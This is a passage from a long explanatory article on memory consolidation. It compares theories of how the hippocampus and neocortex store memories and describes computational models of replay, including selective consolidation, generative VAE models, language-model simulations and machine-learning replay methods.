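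Researchers can't check most of what a patient reports about her childhood, so St-Laurent and colleagues showed short video clips to people with epilepsy or surgical damage in one temporal lobe. These patients recalled what happened in the clips about as well as other people did, or only slightly worse, but recalled far fewer of the sights and sounds. Their memories of old personal events showed the same pattern. But the patients had seen the clips recently, so the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that some memories of old events become independent of the hippocampus.

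### Scanning memories as they change

Brain scans of healthy people avoid the problem of damage that spreads. In *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term*, Harand, Bertran and colleagues (2012) followed individual memories in 18 young adults, who first studied 192 pictures. Three days later, in a scanner, they saw 96 of these pictures mixed with 60 new ones and took a test in which they could answer "remember" (R) or "know" (K). After the scan, they justified each R answer with a specific detail. They took the test again at three months, with the same 96 old pictures and different new ones. R answers fell from 44 to 28 per cent of the old pictures, while K answers stayed at about 22 per cent.

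The researchers compared pictures that received an R both times with pictures that received an R first and a K later. The table gives average activity in the hippocampus, on the study's own scale.

| Pictures and region | 3 days | 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| R then K, whole hippocampus | 0.85 | −0.17 |
| R both times, whole hippocampus | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| R both times, anterior part | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| R both times, posterior part | 0.68 | 0.65 |

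Hippocampal activity depended much more on whether people still remembered the occasion than on how old the memory was. But even for pictures that people still remembered, activity stayed level only in the posterior hippocampus. The repeated test is another weakness, because participants who gave an R at three months may have been remembering the first scan or the interview after it. Harand and colleagues argue that the scans did not just pick up new learning during the tests, since activity fell in the anterior part, which earlier work had linked to learning. Even so, activity in the hippocampus during recall does not show that recall depends on it.

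It is hard to separate the effect of a memory's age from the effect of its detail. In a 2021 study by Gilmore and colleagues, participants described events as recent as the same day and as old as 5 to 10 years, and posterior hippocampal activity was lower for older events. Gilmore and colleagues took this as support for the standard model. Moscovitch and Gilboa replied that the descriptions of older events also contained fewer details, so their own theory predicts the same decline.

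Other researchers have asked what kind of detail goes missing. Krenz, Alink and colleagues (2023), in *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature*, showed 52 people 60 pictures, three times each. Half took a recognition test the next day and the other half after 28 days. The test included new pictures, called lures, that resembled an old picture in meaning, resembled one in appearance, or were unrelated. For example, if the old picture showed rental bicycles in Sweden, a lure with a similar meaning might show rental bicycles in Berlin.

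People recognised 92 per cent of the old pictures after one day and 76 per cent after 28. The longer delay also made them more likely to accept lures with a similar meaning, and this increase was larger than the increase for other lures. Krenz and colleagues found no clear increase for lures that only looked similar. At 28 days, lures with a similar meaning made up 53 per cent of the new pictures that people wrongly called old. People still knew what had been in the pictures, so their memories had apparently not just blurred over time.

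This result agrees with trace transformation theory, but the brain data do not fit the theory's claim that the posterior hippocampus supports detail and the anterior hippocampus supports gist. After 28 days, activity patterns from the original viewing returned more strongly in the posterior part, and they were linked to the general meaning of the pictures, with no clear link to visual detail. Specific patterns in the anterior part declined.

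### Forgetting without consolidation

Contextual binding theory, proposed in 2019, is a more radical alternative. According to this theory, memories of events never consolidate to the neocortex, and the hippocampus ties each item in an event to its context, which includes the place, the time and the person's mood. Context changes gradually, so experiences close together in time share much of it and compete when the person later tries to recall one of them.

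In 1900 Müller and Pilzecker reported that people forgot more of a list of nonsense syllables if they learned another list straight afterwards than if they learned it some minutes later. They concluded that new memories need time to set. Contextual binding theory explains this differently: the second list does more harm when it comes sooner because it shares more context with the first. The theory also predicts that material learned *before* a list will interfere with memory for it. Many experiments have found this effect, which a process that starts only after learning cannot easily explain.

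Sleep can help for the same reason, because a sleeping person learns little that could interfere. As little as an hour of sleep reduces forgetting. The theory's proponents argue that if this happened because the hippocampus trains the neocortex during sleep, patients with hippocampal damage should forget unusually fast over delays that include a night's sleep. In the studies so far, these patients forget at normal rates.

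Replay seems to be a problem for this theory, but its proponents suggest that replay is activity left over from learning, which fades as the context changes. Critics replied that replay can continue for ten hours, can occur as often for an earlier place as for the current one, and can favour weakly learned material, none of which looks like fading activity. They also cited experiments in which disrupting the coordination between hippocampal ripples and bursts of neocortical activity during sleep impaired memory. The proponents answered that such disruption might damage the memory trace itself. They agreed that the evidence was compatible with a modified form of consolidation, and they left open whether the hippocampus helps the neocortex learn facts.

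### Findings that separate the accounts

| Finding | Transfer | Transformation | Contextual binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage spares old facts more than recent ones | Predicts it | Predicts it | Can explain it by repeated reminders |
| After a month, people confuse pictures with similar meanings | Can explain it | Predicts it | Can explain it |
| Damage limited to the hippocampus removes detail from events of all ages | Conflicts with it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
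| A reminder makes an old, general fear specific again | Hard to explain | Predicts it | Can explain it by the restored context |
| Earlier learning interferes with later learning | No prediction | No prediction | Predicts it |
| Replay can favour weakly learned material | Can explain it | No prediction | Hard to explain |

The third row matters most for the transfer view, but its evidence comes from few patients. Proponents of contextual binding theory collected published cases of damage confined to the hippocampus and found eight patients who had taken a standard test of autobiographical memory. Only one had lost more memories from recent periods than from remote ones, and that patient's reports contained no details of particular events. But Harand and colleagues considered a wider set of patients and animals and found as many reports of graded loss as of ungraded loss.

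Recent work has not settled the matter. In the imaging study *Temporal specialization of the neural memory system*, people who retrieved old face-name pairs used brain networks associated with both episodic and semantic memory. This fits the view that two versions of a memory coexist, but a person can also know a name as a fact while happening to remember an occasion. The review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* still presents the standard model and multiple trace theory as competitors. Moscovitch and Gilboa would drop the idea of systems consolidation and study how memories change over a lifetime, because they suspect that the detailed and general versions may both begin to form during the event.

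## The selective view: only what generalises should be consolidated

According to trace transformation theory, the hippocampus keeps the details of an event while its general content is stored elsewhere, but the theory has no formula for deciding which parts of an experience count as general. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) offered one in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*. They argue that the neocortex should learn a relation from replay only while doing so improves its predictions about new situations, and that an unpredictable relation should stay in the hippocampus permanently.

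Their example is a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. She watches birds fly and swim, eats sweet strawberries, and sees that her father's shirt is the same colour as the strawberries. Birds and strawberries will be much the same on other days, so what she learns about them should consolidate. The shirt's matching colour was a coincidence. She may remember it as part of that day, but only with the help of her hippocampus.

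This problem did not arise in McClelland's earlier simulations, because their facts about robins and penguins were always true. He said in Quanta Magazine's *The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It* (2023) that the new theory "addresses aspects of generalization" that his group had not thought about in the 1990s.

### A teacher, a student and a notebook

Sun and colleagues' model has three small networks. The teacher represents the environment. It takes 100 input numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and then adds some random noise, ε:

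*y* = *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀ + ε

The inputs could be the activity of neurons that respond to wings and flight, and *y* could be the activity of a neuron that helps represent the word "bird". The student represents the neocortex. It predicts *y* from the same inputs, using 100 adjustable weights that all start at zero.

The notebook represents the hippocampus. It has 2,000 units, each either on or off. For each experience, it switches on a random 5 per cent of them and, after a single exposure, strengthens the connections among these units and between them and the student. Later, the notebook starts from random activity and settles into one of its stored patterns, which reactivates the inputs and output of that experience in the student. The student's weights then change by gradient descent to reduce the gap between its prediction and the reactivated output. If the notebook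 starts from a partial cue instead, it completes the pattern, which is how the model recalls an event.

Sun and colleagues measured two kinds of error. The memory error is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the outputs in its stored experiences. The generalisation error is the same average over new experiences that the teacher could produce. The lowest possible generalisation error depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. At an SNR of 4, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in *y* and noise for the other 20.

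In the main simulations the notebook stored 100 experiences. It could recall them from the start, but it was useless for new cases, because a new set of 100 numbers is almost never close to a stored one. The student learned more slowly, and how much it gained from replay depended on how noisy the teacher was. Without noise, more replay always improved its predictions. At an SNR of 4, its predictions for new cases improved at first and then got worse, and at an SNR of 0.05 replay did much more harm than good. Its memory error kept falling in every case, because it was also learning the noise in the stored experiences, which is known as overfitting.

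The noise does not average out, because replay repeats the same 100 experiences with the same noise in them, whereas new experiences would bring new noise.

### When to stop replaying

Advani and Saxe had already worked out the mathematics in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), and both later worked on the theory with Sun. The main idea can be shown with a single weight. Let *s* be the variance of the true weight and *n* the variance of the noise, so that SNR = *s*/*n*. Noise makes the weight that best fits the stored experiences slightly wrong. This error has variance *n*/λ, where λ measures how much information the stored experiences contain about the weight.

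Replay moves the student's weight from zero towards this slightly wrong value. When it has covered a fraction *p* of the distance, its average squared error is

*s* · (1 − *p*)² + (*n*/λ) · *p*²

The first term is the part of the rule that the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks with replay. The second is the noise it has absorbed, and it grows. After a time *t*, the student has covered *p* = 1 − exp(−λ*t*/τ) of the distance, where τ is larger for a slower learner. The total error is lowest at

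*p* = SNR · λ / (SNR · λ + 1)

which the student reaches at *t* = (τ/λ) · ln(SNR · λ + 1).

The table applies this to three relations that the museum-goer might learn on her Monday walks. The ratios are invented, λ is 1, and *s* and *n* add up to 1. The errors exclude the noise in new experiences, which no learner could predict.

| Relation | SNR | Error before replay | Best point to stop | Error at that point | Error after unlimited replay |
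|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondays and a locked museum | No noise | 1.00 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Mondays and quiet streets | 4 | 0.80 | 80% of the way | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Mondays and rain | 0.05 | 0.048 | 5% of the way | 0.045 | 0.952 |

For rain, stopping replay at the best moment hardly helps, and unlimited replay makes the error 20 times larger than at the start. She would come to expect rain on Mondays because a few of her Mondays happened to be wet.

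Overfitting gets worse when λ is small. If λ were 0.1, unlimited replay would raise the error for quiet streets to 2.0, two and a half times what it was before she learned anything. Advani and Saxe showed that very small values of λ are most common when a network has about as many weights as examples. The data determine every weight well when there are many more examples than weights, and if there are far fewer, training leaves many combinations of weights unchanged, so those combinations absorb no noise.

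Sun and colleagues' main simulations use 100 weights and 100 experiences, and overfitting is worst when these numbers are equal. The neocortex has vastly more connections than anyone has experiences in a day, and Advani and Saxe found that long training does less harm to very large networks. In their equations, when a student network has ten times as many weights as experiences, unlimited replay adds almost nothing to its error at an SNR of 4 but triples it at an SNR of 0.05. The case for keeping near-random coincidences out of the neocortex is therefore stronger than the case for stopping replay early on fairly reliable relations.

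"Unpredictable" here means unpredictable for a particular learner. If the outcome depends on something the learner can't observe, or on a rule too complex for it to represent, the part it can't model acts like noise. To a child who doesn't know the days of the week, the museum's closures look random. A relation can be arbitrary and still be predictable. Nothing about the word "Paris" implies France, but Paris is always given as the capital, so Sun and colleagues treat such facts as free of noise.

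### Why amnesia would be uneven

Sun and colleagues simulated hippocampal damage by removing the notebook at different times, then tested what the student could still recall. In the one-weight example, the memory score is 1 − (1 − *p*)², on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect recall). If replay of each relation stops at its best point, damage at *t* = 0.5τ leaves 63 per cent of the memory for both the locked museum and the quiet streets. Damage at 3τ leaves over 99 per cent of the memory for the museum and 96 per cent for the streets. For rain, damage at either time leaves 9 per cent.

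Memories of the museum and the streets therefore show Ribot's gradient, while memory for the rain is lost equally severely however old it is. If replay continued without limit, as in the standard model, all three would show a gradient. The simulations also showed no amnesia when the student had learned a very predictable relation before the new experiences arrived. Similarly, the rats in Tse's experiment quickly learned new flavours that fitted a familiar arena.

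On the selective view, the same patient could lose different parts of one memory to different degrees. H.M. recognised faces that had been famous before his operation, and a face goes reliably with a name, whereas the events of a particular afternoon are mostly coincidence. The transformation view explains this contrast by the amount of detail, but Sun and colleagues think predictability matters instead. The two views predict different outcomes for memories such as the exact words of a song, which are detailed but the same every time.

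The theory is hard to apply to past experiments because nobody knows how to measure the SNR of a real experience. A rat that gets 15 shocks in a box has encountered a very reliable relation if each shock counts as a separate experience, but it has only one example if the whole session counts as one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's match with published results depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

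### How a brain might choose what to replay

A brain can't check its predictions against experiences it hasn't had yet, but Sun and colleagues describe ways to estimate when to stop consolidating. A system could set aside about a tenth of its stored experiences, never train on them, and stop when its predictions for them get worse. It could also use the speed of early learning as a clue, since predictable relations are faster to learn. Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain reserves memories for testing and suspect that it relies on cruder signals, such as frequency. In that case, misinformation heard every day would consolidate better than rare advice from a wise source, although under the theory the advice should consolidate better.

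Sharp-wave ripples that occur while an animal is awake are one candidate for such a signal. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in mice that ran through a figure-of-eight maze, alternating left and right turns for water. The pattern of activity drifted during each session, so it revealed the mouse's position and also which block of five trials it was in. On some trials, ripples occurred when the mice stopped to drink. About a third of these ripples replayed a path through the maze, most often from the current trial. During sleep afterwards, the mice mostly replayed the blocks of trials they had replayed most while awake (correlation 0.86). Replay during sleep before the maze showed no such match.

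Yang and colleagues propose that waking ripples tag experiences for consolidation. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) found a similar link in rats that ran on two tracks. The number of waking replays predicted which track the rats replayed more in sleep. They also replayed a track more in sleep if they had run more laps on it, and less if it was familiar.

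Neither result shows that the waking ripples cause the selection, since something else about a trial, such as the animal's alertness, could increase replay both times. A better test is to interrupt the ripples, which Deceuninck and colleagues did in rats that repeatedly had to learn new locations. The rats' memory did not suffer (*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, 2024). The tags might still affect what sleep strengthens later. But a tag on a whole trial could not separate the predictable relations within an experience from the coincidences, as Sun and colleagues' theory requires.

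Other researchers think replay favours weak memories. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) taught 24 people about 15 invented satellites in three classes. Satellites in a class shared most of their parts, and most also had a unique part. After a memory test, participants saw each satellite repeatedly in a brain scanner so the researchers could identify the pattern of hippocampal activity it produced. They then looked for these patterns while the participants rested.

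The satellites that people had remembered worst were replayed most, though the correlation between memory and replay averaged only −0.145. Twelve hours later, the participants rested in the scanner before a second test, and the satellites that were replayed more during this rest were remembered better (a correlation of 0.112). Both relationships disappeared when the researchers shuffled satellite labels within a class, so the patterns seemed to represent individual satellites. Replay also predicted improvement between the tests, but only in the half of the participants who had slept.

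In the group that slept, scores for features shared by a class rose by about 14 percentage points, while scores for unique features stayed about the same. This fits the selective view particularly well, because shared features are the ones that help with a new satellite. But the link between weak memory and replay was no different for shared features than for unique ones, so the experiment does not show that replay selected what generalises.

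A third proposal ranks memories by their value for future decisions. In 2018 Mattar and Daw calculated how much extra reward an animal could expect from replaying one step of a journey and updating its estimate of where that step leads. *Exploring replay* builds on their account, in which the value of a replay is the product of two quantities:

value of replay = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would get on each visit to a place because the update improved its choice there. Need is the number of times it expects to visit that place, with earlier visits counting for more. If an update would earn a rat two extra drops of water per visit and the rat expects three visits, the update's value is six. An update that would earn ten extra drops in a place the rat has a one-in-ten chance of visiting has a value of only one.

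Mattar and Daw simulated an animal that always replayed the step with the highest value. It learned a maze faster than one that replayed steps at random. Before a run, it tended to replay the path ahead, where need is high. After an unexpected reward, it replayed its path backwards, because the steps that led there had become more valuable. Recordings from rats show replay in the same two directions.

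A real animal would struggle to use this formula, since it can't know an update's gain before making it. Diekmann and colleagues (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, proposed a simpler rule. It favours experiences that are frequent, rewarded or similar to the last one replayed, and temporarily avoids repeating an experience after replaying it. In simulations, it performed nearly as well as Mattar and Daw's.

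Replay seems to have purposes besides planning. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, more so when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which could protect those memories from fading. If the brain replays experiences for several reasons, it need not select them by how well they generalise.

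### Machines that select their experience

Early stopping is a standard method for avoiding overfitting in machine learning. Engineers hold back some of their data and end training when the network's error on that data begins to rise. In Advani and Saxe's linear model, stopping at the right moment gave an error within 3 per cent of the lowest any method could achieve, provided the weights started near zero.

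The software agent's owners could train on five of its six logs and test on the sixth. Learning to start the database would help the model predict the sixth log, but memorising the times and error numbers in the other five would not. But one log is a very small test. Early stopping also ends training on everything at the same time, whereas Sun and colleagues' theory calls for a different stopping point for each relation.

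Engineers can also choose which experiences to replay. DQN, the Atari-playing system, sampled its stored steps uniformly. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, sampled surprising steps more often. Their measure of surprise was the temporal-difference error, δ, which compares the reward the network expected from a move with the reward it received plus what it expects from then on. They gave each step *i* a priority *pᵢ* equal to the size of its error plus a small constant, and drew it with probability

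*P*(*i*) = *pᵢ*^α / Σ *pₖ*^α

When α is 0, every step is equally likely to be sampled. At 0.6, a value that Schaul and colleagues used, a step with an error of 1 is sampled about four times as often as one with an error of 0.1. Because this sampling over-represents surprising steps, they also made smaller weight changes for steps that came up often. DQN with prioritised replay beat DQN with uniform replay in 41 of 49 games.

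The method helps most when useful experiences are rare. Suppose a program earns a reward only after 16 correct moves in a row, with two options each time. Random play would succeed on average once in 65,536 attempts, so uniform replay would mostly repeat failures.

But a large error can also come from noise. Suppose a move earns either 0 or 2 points on the toss of a coin. The best prediction is 1, and it is wrong by 1 every time, so the program keeps replaying a move it can learn nothing more from. Schaul and colleagues recognised that noisy rewards could mislead their method. Schapiro and colleagues' finding raises the same problem for brains. A memory can be weak because it needs more practice or because there is no pattern to learn.

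Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separated these two cases by training several networks on different parts of the same experience. More learning should help where the networks disagree, but if they agree that the outcome varies, the variation is probably noise. The researchers prioritised steps whose reducible uncertainty was large compared with the noise, also considering how far the networks' predictions were from the target. On 57 Atari games, this outperformed prioritised replay based on error alone. It is the closest machine counterpart to Sun and colleagues' proposal, although it changes how often an experience is replayed, not when replay should end.

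### What would show that brains do this

Sun and colleagues calculated what a brain should do to generalise well, but the brain may have evolved a cruder method. Janelia Research Campus, where several of them worked, said the next step was to test experimentally whether the theory can predict how much a memory consolidates.

In 2014 Sweegers and colleagues came close with an experiment in which people learned to associate faces with positions on a screen. A hidden rule determined half of the positions, and the rest were random. Over time, activity in a face-processing area became more closely coupled with activity in a spatial area when people recalled positions that followed the rule. The coupling weakened for the random positions. This looks like selective consolidation, but the researchers did not rigorously test the difference. The result is also problematic as evidence for the theory.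 If each face always kept its own position, the random pairs were as reliable as "Paris is the capital of France", so by Sun and colleagues' reasoning they should have consolidated too.

A better experiment would vary the reliability of the pairs. Mice could learn that one pattern always means water on the left, another means it 75 per cent of the time, and a third half the time. The experimenters would show each pattern equally often and give equal amounts of water, so that neither frequency nor reward could explain the result. They would then temporarily switch off the hippocampus after different delays. The selective view predicts that the mice will increasingly manage without the hippocampus for the reliable pattern, but will still need it to remember individual trials with the unreliable ones. If memories of those trials also become independent of the hippocampus, and the mice's predictions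 for new trials get worse as a result, the selective view is wrong about what consolidation optimises.

Researchers would also have to find the signal that controls the selection. Sun and colleagues suggest the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, which suppresses replay and may represent how random the environment is. If it does mark experiences as unpredictable, raising it while a mouse learns a reliable pattern should keep that memory dependent on the hippocampus for longer.

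## The reconstructive view: the neocortex learns to regenerate experience

The student network in Sun and colleagues' theory only has to predict one number, but the museum-goer remembers her wet visit as a whole scene, with a street, a door and a grey sky. Parts of that scene may be wrong. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people construct such scenes as they recall them, instead of retrieving a copy. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) builds this idea into a model of consolidation in which the hippocampus trains the neocortex to regenerate experiences. The trained network can also imagine new scenes and supply facts.

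### Replaying events from noise

The model's hippocampus does the same job as Sun and colleagues' notebook. It is an autoassociative network, meaning one that completes stored patterns, of a type called a modern Hopfield network. Each event gets a memory unit that links all the features present in that event, so one exposure is enough to store it. When a cue arrives, the network measures its similarity, *s*, to every stored event and gives event *i* the weight

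weight*ᵢ* = exp(β · *sᵢ*) / Σ exp(β · *sⱼ*)

Its output is a weighted average of the stored events. Suppose a cue has similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to three museum visits. When β is 20, the value that Spens and Burgess used, the closest visit gets 98 per cent of the weight, so the output is almost entirely that visit. When β is 1, it gets only 40 per cent, and the output mixes all three.

As in the notebook, replay starts from random activity, which brings back a memory because the noise resembles some stored events more than others. The researchers stored 10,000 simple pictures, each showing a coloured object in a coloured room, then fed the network noise 10,000 times and collected the pictures it produced.

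These pictures became the training data for the model's neocortex, a variational autoencoder (VAE). One half of it, the encoder, squeezes the 12,288 numbers in each picture (64 by 64 pixels in three colours) into 20 numbers called latent variables. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from those 20. Gradient descent adjusts both halves to reduce

loss = reconstruction error + divergence

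The reconstruction error is the average difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The divergence measures how much the latent variables differ from a bell-shaped distribution. Keeping it small means that 20 numbers drawn at random from that distribution will usually decode into a plausible picture. Twenty numbers can't record every pixel separately, so the network has to learn what the pictures have in common, for example that a wall is usually one colour all over.

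The trained VAE can rebuild a whole picture from a damaged one, which is the model's version of recalling a consolidated event. It can also turn made-up latent variables into a scene that never occurred. Questions about a scene can be answered directly from the latent variables, without generating a picture. A simple classifier learned to identify an object's shape from them using only 200 examples, even though the VAE had not been trained to identify shapes. The classifier became more accurate as the VAE's pictures improved. On this account, semantic memory is a by-product of learning to regenerate experience.

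### What the hippocampus still has to store

The hippocampus would waste space by storing a typical street if the neocortex can already reconstruct one. Spens and Burgess therefore extended the model. When a new scene arrives, the VAE tries to reproduce it, and the Hopfield network stores the latent variables and any pixels whose error exceeds a set threshold. At recall, the network retrieves both. The decoder turns the latent variables into a typical scene, and the stored pixels replace the parts where the original scene was unusual. For the museum-goer, the neocortex might supply the street and the door, while the hippocampus supplies the details of her cousin.

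A threshold of zero gives perfect recall but uses the most storage. In tests on pictures with added white squares, a higher threshold saved space but lost more of the squares.

As the VAE improves, it predicts more of the details of an experience, and Spens and Burgess propose that the hippocampal trace eventually becomes unnecessary. They did not simulate the trace fading, but they showed that with training the VAE's reconstructions improve and facts can be read more accurately from its latent variables. The amnesia gradient follows if older memories have been replayed more. Sun and colleagues would leave a coincidence such as the cousin's visit in the hippocampus permanently, whereas Spens and Burgess allow the neocortex to learn it eventually.

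The model also offers a compromise between the transfer and transformation views. Its decoder sends signals back to the sensory neocortex through the hippocampal formation, which includes the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Damage to the whole formation leaves the latent variables elsewhere in the neocortex intact, so the patient still knows facts about old events but can't re-experience them, much like K.C. If the damage destroys the Hopfield network but spares the decoder, the patient can still regenerate events that consolidated before the damage. In semantic dementia, a disease that destroys general knowledge, people lose memories of old events more than of recent ones. The model can explain this as damage to the generative network, since recent events still have a hippocampal trace.

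This flexibility makes the model hard to test. If a patient can relive her childhood, researchers can infer that her decoder is intact, and if she can't, that it is damaged. Neither result counts against the model unless researchers can locate the decoder on a scan before they test her memory.

### Errors that lean towards the typical

A network that fills gaps with what is typical of its training data should make errors in a predictable direction. Spens and Burgess trained a VAE on handwritten digits, and its reconstructions of different 3s, for example, looked more alike than the originals. They also gave a VAE scenes that were unusually zoomed in or out, and its reconstructions were closer to the normal view. People similarly tend to remember a close-up as showing more of its surroundings than it did (boundary extension) and a distant view as showing less, although researchers still argue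 about when each error occurs.

In a classic experiment by Carmichael and colleagues, people saw ambiguous sketches after learning what category to expect, and their later drawings looked more like members of that category. Similarly, the extended model recalled a blurred shape as more like a cube or more like a sphere, depending on which one's latent variables the researchers had stored with it.

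Another test used lists of related words. People who study such a list often recall a related word that was not on it, called a lure. The researchers trained a VAE on the words in thousands of simple stories, then stored each list as latent variables plus a label for the occasion. Given the label, the model often recalled the lure, and longer lists made this more likely, as they do in people. It also added "vet" to the list whose lure was "doctor". These errors appeared before the model had consolidated the list, because the hippocampal trace already relied on concepts from the neocortex.

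Because so much of a recalled scene is prediction, it is unclear how much of it is memory. Spens and Burgess give the example of someone who knows, as facts, who came to her eighth birthday party and what present they brought. She could generate a scene with the right guest and present, and it might feel like remembering. *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations* holds that a representation counts as a memory only if it is causally connected to the past event. By that standard, if the museum-goer's brain added a grey sky because the sky is usually grey when it rains, she does not remember the grey sky, even if it was grey that day.

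### How concepts could get into the hippocampus

The extended model stores the VAE's latent variables in the hippocampus, but further training changes what those variables mean, so old traces gradually decode into the wrong scene. Spens and Burgess suggest that the brain stores more stable concepts instead, but they copied the latent variables in their simulations.

*From episodes to concepts and back*, a preprint from October 2025, proposes how the two regions come to share a set of concepts. At first, the hippocampus and its surroundings store events in purely sensory terms. During replay, activity becomes sparser (fewer neurons fire at once), which lets the neocortex pick out parts that recur in overlapping episodes. The museum-goer's neocortex might separate "door" from "rain" because each also occurs without the other. In this way the neocortex builds a dictionary of connected concepts.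 Its spontaneous activity then imprints these concepts back onto the hippocampal region, where some neurons come to respond to a concept.

Later events can then be encoded in the new vocabulary, which makes their recall and replay more accurate in the simulations. The new vocabulary also helps the neocortex build higher-order concepts out of the ones it has. The model uses learning rules that real neurons could plausibly follow, whereas the VAE depends on backpropagation, which calculates each weight's share of the error using information that probably isn't available at a single connection in the brain. The model also differs from McClelland's account of fast learning in that familiar material is easier to learn partly because the hippocampus can store it better.

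### A language model as the neocortex

Pictures and unordered word lists leave out the order of events. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, replaced the VAE with language models. The weights represent the neocortex, the context window represents working memory, and an external memory store represents the hippocampus. Fine-tuning on replayed sequences represents consolidation.

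In the main experiment, Mistral 7B, an openly available language model, stood in for the neocortex, and the events were 500 stories of a few sentences each. A small extra network compressed each story into a vector that takes up a single token, or word fragment, in the context window. The full model also stored the phrases that were hardest to predict from that vector. For example, it stored a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium as a vector plus the detail that she took a nap on the way. Mistral rebuilt the story from these and added that her favourite part was the shark tank.

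To simulate consolidation, the researchers kept only the vectors. Mistral rebuilt each story from its vector, and they trained a LoRA adapter on these reconstructions, not on the originals. In one original, a woman called Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job, arrives an hour late and makes a bad impression. The reconstruction added that she got lost looking for the office. After training, Mistral could retell the story without the store, and its version still had Jane struggling to find the office, so training had put the invented detail into the weights along with the real ones.

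The model also learned facts from the stories. Before training, it answered that Jane was late because of traffic, and afterwards that she had overslept. Its accuracy on 50 such questions rose after training. But each question quoted the opening of one story and asked about something in that story, so the test measured knowledge of single episodes, not of anything the stories had in common.

A second experiment did test general knowledge. The researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2 Medium, from scratch on walks through 100,000 imaginary places. Each place was a three-by-three grid with a random two-letter name for every location. After a single pass through the data, the model could complete walks through places that were not in its training data. For instance, it could return to the start after going north, east, south and west. It also worked on larger grids.

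In a further test, the model had to combine two stored walks through a new place to answer a question. It did better with both walks in its context window than without them, and better than a baseline that picked a random location from the stored walks. The model applied a rule held in its weights to the particular names held in the store. This is close to what happened at the museum door, except that the network trained on two million walks and the woman learned from six visits.

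### The War of the Ghosts

Bartlett gave students a story called "The War of the Ghosts" and asked them to retell it after various delays. Their retellings shifted towards what they already knew about the world. When Bergman and Roediger repeated the experiment decades later, the share of recalled statements with major distortions rose as the delay grew.

Spens and Burgess compressed the same story, had Mistral reconstruct it, and trained Mistral on the reconstruction. When they gave the trained model the story's opening words, the version it produced differed more from the original than the reconstruction had. They call the consolidated memory an "approximation of an approximation".

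To find out where the errors came from, they first trained five copies of Mistral, each on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about a different subject, and then trained each copy on the full original story. In the health copy's version, a doctor bandaged the wounded man. In the sport copy's version, the men played football, and in the politics copy's version, a court acquitted them. Bartlett couldn't choose what his students had learned before the experiment, so this is stronger evidence than he could get that prior knowledge causes such errors, at least in the model.

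The model's errors resemble the students' in direction, but their sizes aren't comparable because Bergman and Roediger counted distorted statements, whereas Spens and Burgess counted new words and measured how much the meaning of the whole text had changed. The number of new words also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words. Bergman and Roediger's participants retold the story several times, so earlier retellings may have caused some of the later errors. The story is also famous enough that it may have been in Mistral's original training data.

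Comparisons with other data have similar limits. When people retold an event from their lives months after first describing it, their accounts were less concrete, detailed and specific. Mistral's stories declined on the same three measures after compression and again after training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored both the human accounts and Mistral's stories.

When the researchers continued training Mistral on new stories, 50 at a time, it forgot the old ones faster than they would expect a person to. They suggest that the brain protects old memories in some way the model lacks, perhaps because the neocortex generates its own replay.

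### Machines that rehearse what they generate

Engineers had already tried this remedy. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal for networks whose original training data was no longer available. Before teaching the network something new, the trainer feeds it random inputs and records its answers. The trainer then adds these pairs to the new training data so that the network keeps giving the same answers.

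But random inputs look nothing like real photographs. In 2017 Shin and colleagues trained a second network to generate realistic examples of past data, which the main network then labelled, a method that became known as generative replay. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020), van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias tested it on handwritten digits that arrived two at a time, 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on. At the end the network had to tell all ten apart. Generative replay was the only method tested that succeeded, and the ones that failed included methods that protect important weights from change.

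Replay worked even when it was sparse or poor. One generated digit for every 128 real ones was enough to beat all the other methods, and blurry digits from a tiny generator worked almost as well as clear ones. van de Ven and colleagues suspected that keeping an ability is much easier than learning it. To check, they reset the network's weights before each new pair of digits, so that it had to relearn the old ones from replay alone. Sparse or poor replay was then no longer enough.

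Ordinary generative replay failed on harder problems, such as colour photographs or a series of more than about 15 tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore removed the separate generator. Their network used its own feedback connections to generate internal patterns of activity, and replayed those instead of finished pictures. It learned 100 tasks in a row better than the best earlier method, and on the photographs it outperformed earlier methods that store no data. This result makes it more plausible that abstract patterns would be enough for the brain, if the brain replays anything.

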